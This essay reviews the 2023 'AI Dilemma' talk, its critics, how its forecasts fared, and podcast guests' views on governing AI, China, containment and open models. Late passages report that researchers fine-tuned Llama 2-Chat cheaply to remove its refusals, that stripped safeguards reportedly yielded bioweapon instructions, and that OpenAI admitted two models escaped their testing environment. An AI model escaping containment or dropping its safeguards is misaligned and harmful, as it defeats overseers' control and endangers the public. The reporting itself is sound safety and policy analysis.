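Harris and CHT do have an incentive to alarm people, since the web pages for the podcast's AI episodes end with a request for donations. That is a reason to check their claims, but not proof that any of them is false. Weiss-Blatt's checklist doesn't fit the talk well, because Harris set extinction scenarios aside and said he didn't want to stop research. It fits some of his later interviews better. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) describes one from May 2023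 with the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Harris compared consumer AI to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, and when Beck suggested throwing it into the volcano, Harris agreed. He also said he would turn down a cure for cancer, the disease that killed his mother, if it came with a demon attached.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the most systematic case. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) describes a cycle in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. Its examples are printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. Newspapers once blamed novels for suicides and jazz for murder, and a physician in Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro conclude that lawmakers should hold off on any rules aimed at generative AI until the panic passes.

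All three historical examples come from the arts, and in each the fears proved exaggerated. Fears about leaded petrol and asbestos proved justified. Grady and Castro also say that alarmists exaggerate to attract funding. Their think tank is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which takes money from technology companies, so readers may want to apply the same suspicion to them.

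### How the hosts replied

Harris and Raskin responded on 11 May with an episode about five "myths". Their arguments, as summarized in the Center for Humane Technology's notes, meet some of these objections better than others.

They told people who said AI's benefits outweigh its harms that a dysfunctional society would realise few of those benefits. This is a reasonable answer to Levy if the harms are severe enough to break institutions, but not if they are ordinary harms, which a society can suffer while still getting new medicines. They largely repeated the talk's answer on China.

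They came closest to Sifry when they said that the biggest danger comes from normal use of AI in an economy that already rewards harm, not from bad actors. That claim is about corporate power rather than gadgets. Such a problem is also much harder to fix, because slowing down chatbot releases would do little about the "late stage capitalism" mentioned in the notes.

The hosts' boldest reply was to the objection "it's just a tool." They said anyone could now give GPT-4 a goal, and it would make and carry out a plan on its own. People were running GPT-4 in loops like this in the spring of 2023, but the programs usually got stuck or drifted off task. Agents that reliably finish long tasks came later. According to the notes, there was also no way to hold autonomous agents accountable for what they cause. Yet the hosts had proposed making developers liable, and a month later Harris recommended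 liability to KALW's listeners as a way to slow the companies down.

None of the five myths concerned the talk's own mistakes. The journalist Kara Swisher came closer to addressing them in an interview that the podcast rebroadcast on 2 June as Center for Humane Technology's *Feed Drop* (2023). She told Harris that few people had answered the question behind his extinction figure and that nobody had peer-reviewed the survey. He replied, "Don't trust one survey," The Daily Beast reports. However, the plane comparison in his *New York Times* essay depended on a single survey.

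### "The last human election"

The hosts' most quoted forecast was that "2024 will be the last human election". They meant that human candidates would become figureheads and that whoever had more computing power would win, because AI would write and test the messages and run bots that befriended voters over years. The *New York Times* essay was more careful. It said that by 2028 the presidential race "might no longer be run by humans", a line Grady and Castro cite as an example of fearmongering. That forecast can't be tested until the 2028 race, which is still two years away.

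There was little sign of this in the 2024 elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US election. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton reviewed 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections around the world. In half of them nobody was trying to deceive voters, and in most of the rest a person could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

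Both studies mainly concern fake content, but the hosts worried more about conversations with chatbots, and there the evidence has shifted towards their view. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. The effects on opposing voters were larger in Canada and Poland.

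The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* on nearly 77,000 people in Britain who had discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to pack its answers with facts, increased its persuasiveness more than using a bigger model did. A small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's best once the team had trained it to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate.

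AI can change political opinions in conversation, as the hosts expected, but the forecast that "whoever has the greater compute power will win" looks wrong. If a small model can be trained to persuade nearly as well as a large one, both sides will have a persuasive model. Participants in these experiments were also paid for their attention, whereas a campaign has to get voters to talk to its bot. Nobody has yet tested the most worrying part of the forecast, a friendship between a bot and a voter that lasts for years.

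### Voices, faces and mathematics

Just after describing software that could imitate a voice from three seconds of audio, Harris and Raskin also said that 2023 was the year "all content-based verification breaks". Sifry accepted the warning about scams but thought the claim about verification was hyperbole.

The hosts were right that voices would become less reliable as proof of identity, but Sifry was right about the date. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake colleagues. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington and colleagues at Berkeley, listeners who heard a real voice and its AI clone took them for the same person about 80 percent of the time, so a familiar voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling. Some banks, however, were still accepting voiceprints in 2025, two years after the forecast.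 The hosts also treated the failure of one kind of evidence as the failure of verification in general, but institutions have other checks, such as calling back on a known number or asking for a code from a registered device.

Their forecast about mathematics was the most accurate. They said professional forecasters in a 2021 contest had predicted that AI would take four years to score 52 percent on a set of competition problems. A Google model reached 50 percent within about a year. Raskin expected AI to reach expert level, "probably a hundred percent", during 2023.

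By August 2023, researchers had raised GPT-4's score to 84 percent by letting it write and run code to check its answers. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad had scored 90 percent on a sample of the test. Models reached the mid-nineties in 2024. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Raskin was about a year early on the perfect score and otherwise right.

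### How the critics' own claims have fared

Some critics corrected the hosts' errors and also played down what ChatGPT could do. The Daily Beast, explaining why Murphy was wrong, called ChatGPT "a predictive text bot like the one on your phone" that couldn't teach itself anything. Grady and Castro wrote that it was "only parroting pre-existing writing" about chemistry.

These descriptions now look wrong. The Olympiad problems were new, so a model could not have solved them by averaging or repeating old text. Even "taught itself" has become a reasonable shorthand for some training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that learned to check and revise its own reasoning by being rewarded for correct answers, without being shown worked examples. Mitchell's more careful objections hold up better. She said ChatGPT had no intentions and did not understand language in a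 human-like way, and a high score in mathematics doesn't refute either claim.

The evidence has counted much more against dismissing what AI can do than against dismissing the idea that it will kill everyone. Bender and Hanna (2026) were still mocking talk of existential risk in May 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on it, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast about AI hype. They may be right about extinction, but they can no longer support that view by arguing that the systems can do very little.

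The panic cycle was also a forecast. Grady and Castro gave no dates, and in May 2023 they thought the worst of the hysteria was still to come, so continued fear doesn't strictly refute them. But their claim that fear fades as people become familiar with a technology can be tested. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI barely changed, from 52 to 50 percent. The calm that lawmakers were advised to wait for had still not arrived by September 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described fear and confusion "exploding across politics, AI labs and business".

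### *The AI Doc*

In the talk, the hosts wished for something that would do for AI what *The Day After* did for nuclear war. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026, is partly their attempt to get it. Its producers include Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, who made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. They explained how the film came about in the podcast episode *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*. Wang had listened to hundreds of hours of the show during the pandemic. Harris and Raskin contacted the film-makers soon after ChatGPT came out, and Kwan brought in a third producer, Ted Tremper, by sending him *The AI Dilemma*. This is the talk's best-documented effect, although the people it influenced already admired the hosts.

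The film follows its co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father. He first hears how AI could go wrong, including by causing human extinction. His wife tells him to find some hope, so he talks to people who are excited about the technology. He can't reconcile the two views, so he questions the people building AI, including three of the five chief executives the team approached, but they don't reassure him. The film has about 40 interviewees and gives the optimists their own section, which partly addresses Levy's complaint about the talk.

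Kwan conceded on the podcast that AI is harder to film than nuclear war, which has one obvious worst case. The hosts had also become more careful about their model, *The Day After*. They now said it was no "magic bullet", and quoted Ronald Reagan's diary, where he wrote that the film left him "greatly depressed". Harris still credited it with having "crystallized a mass movement", though the million people in Central Park had turned out long before it aired.

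Raskin reported that audiences of the new film gasped, laughed and were surprised to be moved, but he appears in it and is not a neutral witness. Critics of the industry were wary of the whole conversation before the film opened. Computer Says Maybe, a podcast that ran a series of episodes leading up to the release, complained that Silicon Valley elites were "making up impossible fantasies" and winning with them. Its guest, the campaign strategist Anat Shenker-Osorio, advised opponents to offer people something better. The film was also at a practical disadvantage to its model, *The Day After*, which was free on network television, because people had to buy a ticket for *The AI Doc*.

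## What did the year's guests say about governing AI and preventing catastrophe?

The podcast released 25 episodes in 2023. Judging by the descriptions in Harris and Raskin's *Your Undivided Attention* (2023), 16 were mainly about AI, and three more drew lessons for AI from *Sesame Street*, the food industry and the lawsuits against social media companies. The other six had different subjects, though the ones on brain-reading devices and democracy came close to the topic, and one answered listeners' questions. The show also released 25 episodes in 2022, but none of their descriptions, most of which are in Harris and Raskin (2022), focuses on AI.

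The show went from no episodes on AI to 16, which is a pivot. A stricter count might drop Esther Perel's episode on intimacy or the one on decoding animal calls, but the pivot would still be clear. It wasn't steady, since the show ran five episodes in a row between 8 June and 3 August that were mainly about other subjects. The show also kept its old theory, and the description of its July episode on social media lawsuits presents them as preparation for writing AI laws.

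### Who should make the rules?

Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament for ten years, said in April that AI is hard to regulate but that this is a poor excuse for not trying. According to the takeaways in the Center for Humane Technology's *Can We Govern AI?* (2023), companies keep their data to themselves, so lawmakers and journalists can't inspect it. The product also changes with each update and adapts to each user, and a company based in one country reaches people in all the others. But chemicals, finance and food are complicated and changeable too, and regulating them mostly works.

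Food is an awkward example, because the podcast used it for the opposite purpose in July. It interviewed Michael Moss, whose book *Salt, Sugar, Fat* describes how food companies hooked their customers, and the Center for Humane Technology introduced the industry as a dangerous "race to the bottom". Both views can be right, because food law is good at preventing poisonings, which are sudden and often traceable to a factory, but has done much less about diets that make people ill over thirty years. If AI follows the same pattern, regulators will handle a chatbot that gives people a dangerous recipe better than one that slowly makes them dependent on it, which is the harm the hosts started from.

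Schaake's best point was that enforcement is weak, because regulators have small budgets and a $3 billion fine is just a cost of doing business for a company worth $200 billion. The EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act allow fines of up to 6 and 10 percent, respectively, of a company's worldwide annual turnover. But when the European Commission first fined Apple under the Digital Markets Act, in April 2025, the fine was €500 million, about half a day of Apple's revenue. The EU also passed an AI Act in 2024, then postponed the act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

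In Chicago Booth's *Can Democracy Coexist with Big Tech?*, the economist Luigi Zingales raised a different difficulty with Schaake's later book. He pointed out that China has done the most to regulate the internet, and asked whether that made it the model. The amount of regulation is evidently a poor measure of what Schaake wants, because a government can write many rules without answering to anyone, and she asks who oversees the companies and with what legitimacy.

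Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) under Barack Obama, appeared on 2 November, three days after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Biden required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to share their safety test results. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, so the rule probably covered no model then in use. The hosts welcomed the order as a beginning and called the episode *A First Step Toward AI Regulation with Tom Wheeler* (2023). Raskin read out Thomas Jefferson's argument that institutions must keep pace with new discoveries.

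A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, and Donald Trump cancelled Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Wheeler had a similar experience at the FCC, which adopted net neutrality rules under him in 2015 and repealed them under his successor in 2017. Congress could have made Biden's rules harder to undo by putting them into law, but it still hasn't passed a general law on advanced AI. States such as California and New York have written their own.

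Congress had looked readier to act in September 2023, when Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held the first of his AI Insight Forums. The hosts attended with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other company heads, and described the meeting in the Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023). They had wanted a discussion like this to be televised, but it was held in private, and Senator Elizabeth Warren was among those who objected to that. Schumer said afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should help regulate AI, though this committed nobody to a particular rule. After nine forums, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap in May 2024 that called for $32 billion a year in spending on AI and left most of the rules to Senate committees.

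Courts have gone further than Congress. The lawyer Laura Marquez-Garrett, the guest on 21 July, represented families suing social media companies over harm to young people. Juries in California and New Mexico have since found Meta and Google liable for addictive, harmful products and for failing to protect children, according to the Center for Humane Technology. This is the clearest success for any approach the guests discussed. But people can bring such lawsuits only after someone has been hurt, so they are a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

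### Does competition with China rule out restraint?

In their talk, Harris and Raskin had argued that the United States could slow down partly because Beijing was holding back chatbots it couldn't control. On 31 August they discussed China with Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing about AI, and the journalist Karen Hao. The same day, Baidu opened its chatbot to the Chinese public with government approval.

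Ding's main argument, which doesn't depend on Chinese caution, is that analysts should give more weight to how widely a country adopts new technology, as well as to what it invents. He makes it in a paper recommended in the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI ‘Race’* (2023). China looks weaker on adoption than its famous laboratories suggest. Ding's 2024 book applies the idea to earlier industrial revolutions. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but he argues that the United States pulled ahead because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who brought machine tools into one industry after another. He told The Wire China in *Jeffrey Ding on the Spread of AI* (2024) that political leaders are fixated on the wrong things.

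If Ding is right, having the best model a few months before a rival matters little, and fear of losing the race is a weak reason to skip safety tests. But his theory is also a problem for the hosts, who wanted to slow public deployment. Technology spreads through deployment, so they were offering to give up the part of the lead that Ding thinks matters most. The two positions are compatible only if the delays are short, since adoption across an economy takes decades and a few months of testing would barely affect it.

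Hao warned about the harm of treating science as a contest. She and Sha Hua had reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that cutting research ties with China threatened American progress too. The hosts also recommended a paper by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who argue that modern military technology has become too complex to copy easily. Their argument is much more reassuring about fighter jets than about AI models, because anyone who steals a model's parameter file has a perfect working copy.

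Ding said the American export controls of October 2022 on advanced chips covered only military users, but according to a correction in the notes, exporters need a licence to sell those chips to any user in China. The error matters because the hosts were counting on such controls to preserve the American lead.

The lead in models has shrunk. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. China still appears to be far behind in computing power, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* treats as the real contest. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

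Harris returned to the subject in December 2025 with two other China specialists. The Center for Humane Technology asked whether the two countries were "even running toward the same finish line", which is a better question than how to stay ahead. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

### Can anyone contain the technology?

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and was running a start-up called Inflection AI when he appeared on the podcast on 28 September. He predicted the most productive decade in human history. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Mustafa Suleyman Says We Need to Contain AI* (2023), he argued that people will have to contain AI to get the benefits, and that this includes agreeing to refuse some kinds of progress.

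In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary shut down a technology at any stage. He admits that this has almost never happened, because useful inventions get cheaper and spread. His proposals include audits, more safety research and using the few companies that make advanced chips as choke points. The last is the most practical, since a government can count chips much more easily than it can track ideas. He also suggested in 2023 that developers might need a licence before letting an AI system improve itself. No such licence exists, and in 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

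Harris had heard a reason to doubt that choke points would last. In Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin*, he describes a chart of beliefs that came from people at AI companies. Many of them, he says, agree that very powerful AI will eventually be very cheap to build. If so, controlling chips gains time, and the question is how to use it. *Spotlight on AI*, by Harris, Barcay and Raskin, discusses a workshop in Silicon Valley where the hosts had put a similar question to AI researchers, asking whether they had a plan if things went wrong.

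Suleyman's business was hard to reconcile with his advice. His company, Inflection, had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, much of it to pay for computing power. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with its own podcast, asked him whether it was dangerous for Inflection to train models far larger than GPT-4. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was just as awkward for the show, because it was designed to be a kind and supportive companion and the hosts had warned listeners about such synthetic relationships seven months earlier.

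A company can ask for rules that bind everyone and compete until they arrive without being hypocritical, just as someone can vote for higher taxes without paying extra in the meantime. Inflection had also signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments in July. But nobody could enforce them, and it is hard to see what form of progress the company itself turned down.

Suleyman's later career makes the tension clearer. Sam Harris's *Can We Contain Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) lists superintelligence as a distraction from more pressing problems among the topics of their August 2023 conversation. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, and in November 2025 he set up a superintelligence team there, promising to keep the technology under human control. As head of Microsoft AI, he still called for better governance in Roland Berger's *AI and society*. Containing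 AI in the literal sense has also proved difficult. In 2026, Sebastian Mallaby said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that OpenAI had admitted that two of its models escaped from their testing environment.

### Should powerful models be open?

Open-weight models are the hardest to contain, because a developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The guests on 21 November were Elizabeth Seger, who studied AI governance, and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which investigates how attackers could use AI systems. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Promise and Peril of Open Source AI* (2023) recommends *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report Seger wrote with colleagues.

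Open-source software comes with readable code and a licence to change and share it. Companies often call a model open-source when they publish its parameters but withhold the training data or restrict its use. In their report, Seger's team defines an open-source model as one whose design and parameters are publicly available. They define a foundation model as a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, and a highly capable one as a foundation model that does well on a broad range of tasks, sometimes better than a person.

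The main risk is that anyone with a model's parameters can remove its safeguards or train it further for fraud, hacking or weapons research. Mistakes also spread, because the developer can't make people install a corrected version. Supporters of openness reply that publishing software makes it safer, because more people look for bugs. Seger and her colleagues doubt that this holds for AI models, because programmers can usually patch a bug, but there may be no way to fix a model that helps somebody design a pathogen.

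They also take the benefits of open models seriously. Outside researchers can study these models, more people can build on them, and a handful of companies no longer control so much of the technology. For example, more than a thousand researchers collaborated on BLOOM, a model mentioned in the episode. It writes in 46 human languages, including several that commercial developers had neglected.

Most usefully, the report examines whether each benefit requires full release. Researchers could study a model through special access, or download it after an identity check. A developer could release a model in stages and watch how people use it. To spread money and power more widely, companies could share profits or accept public oversight. Seger's team concludes that some models may soon be too risky to publish, at least at first, and that developers should assess the risks before deciding.

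These alternatives protect research better than they protect independence. A university with special access needs the company's continuing permission, whereas nobody can take back a model it has already downloaded. Because open release can't be reversed, it is both dangerous and a check on corporate power, and no form of access can separate the two. Seger is right, though, that release alone doesn't make AI democratic. In another paper, she distinguishes wider use and development of AI from a fairer share of its profits and a say in its governance. Meta, for example, made the decision to release its Llama models widely on its own.

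Ladish brought experimental evidence that Llama 2-Chat's refusals could not protect against a determined user. Meta had trained the model to refuse harmful requests. For less than $200, Ladish and his co-authors trained the 13-billion-parameter version to stop refusing, and it kept its general abilities. This did not establish how dangerous the altered model was, which depends on the knowledge it contained.

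Harris had already confronted Mark Zuckerberg about this at Schumer's forum. According to the *Washington Post*, he said that his group had stripped Llama 2's safeguards for $800 and obtained instructions for a biological weapon, and Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet. Zuckerberg may well have been right about Llama in 2023, but his answer gets weaker as models improve, because a capable model can also answer follow-up questions and find the user's mistakes, which a web page can't do.

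By Raschka's figures, keeping the best models closed now delays public access to similar abilities by about three months. The US government also can't settle the matter alone, because the strongest open models are Chinese. Trivium China, a research firm, discussed reports in 2026 that China's commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls. Such controls could change how Chinese companies release their models.

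### Whose harms count, and who gets a say?

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, thought that leaders who talked about aligning future AI were neglecting people whom AI was already hurting. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Police use of related technology has led to wrongful arrests. In February 2023, Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false face match.

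Raskin raised superintelligence at least once in the Center for Humane Technology's *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini*, and the episode notes correct his account of Sam Altman's forecast to ten years. Buolamwini worried that such forecasts draw money and lawmakers' attention away from existing victims. That can happen, but her own work also suggests a policy that serves both causes. When she and Deborah Raji repeated the test, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first test hadn't covered had error rates of 22 and 31 percent for the same group. Independent testing, with the results published under the companies' names, seems to have worked, and people worried about catastrophe want it for advanced models too.

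Since then, Detroit's police have agreed not to arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone. At the federal level, by contrast, the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidelines on AI risk.

Divya Siddarth, the guest on 25 May, asked how ordinary people could take part in such decisions. People vote every year or two for representatives who don't reflect everything they care about, and she wanted democratic methods that work more often and in more places. That October, the Collective Intelligence Project, which she co-founded, tried one such method with Anthropic. About 1,000 Americans used a program called Polis to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot.

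Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike and looks for statements that all the groups accept. It scores each statement by, roughly, multiplying together the share of people who agree in each group. A statement supported by 95 percent of a large group and 20 percent of a small one scores 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement with 65 and 60 percent support scores 0.39 and ranks higher, even if the first would easily win a majority vote. This rewards compromise and protects minorities, though it can favour statements too bland for anyone to oppose.

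Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles and found it less biased than a comparison model and about as capable. But the company decided what to do with the result, and said it had used one principle, on disability rights, in Claude 3. The process consulted the public without giving it power, which was the subject of Siddarth's question. No leading laboratory appears to have given a public assembly a binding vote.

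### Who was missing

None of the year's guests was a technical alignment researcher, someone who works on getting AI systems to do reliably what their developers intend. The hosts passed on what lab staff had told them in calls and at the workshop, but listeners never heard a researcher explain which safety methods existed and how they failed. This left a gap in the episodes on regulation, because Schaake wanted enforcers with stronger powers, and those enforcers would need someone to tell them which test would show that a model is safe.

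The show didn't invite a firm sceptic of catastrophic risk either, such as the linguist Emily Bender or Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Buolamwini came closest among the invited guests, but she mainly disagreed about priorities. Kara Swisher asked Harris sharper questions in an interview for her own podcast. The imbalance was greatest on open models. Seger and Ladish both leaned towards caution, and nobody from Meta or the BLOOM project was there to defend full release.
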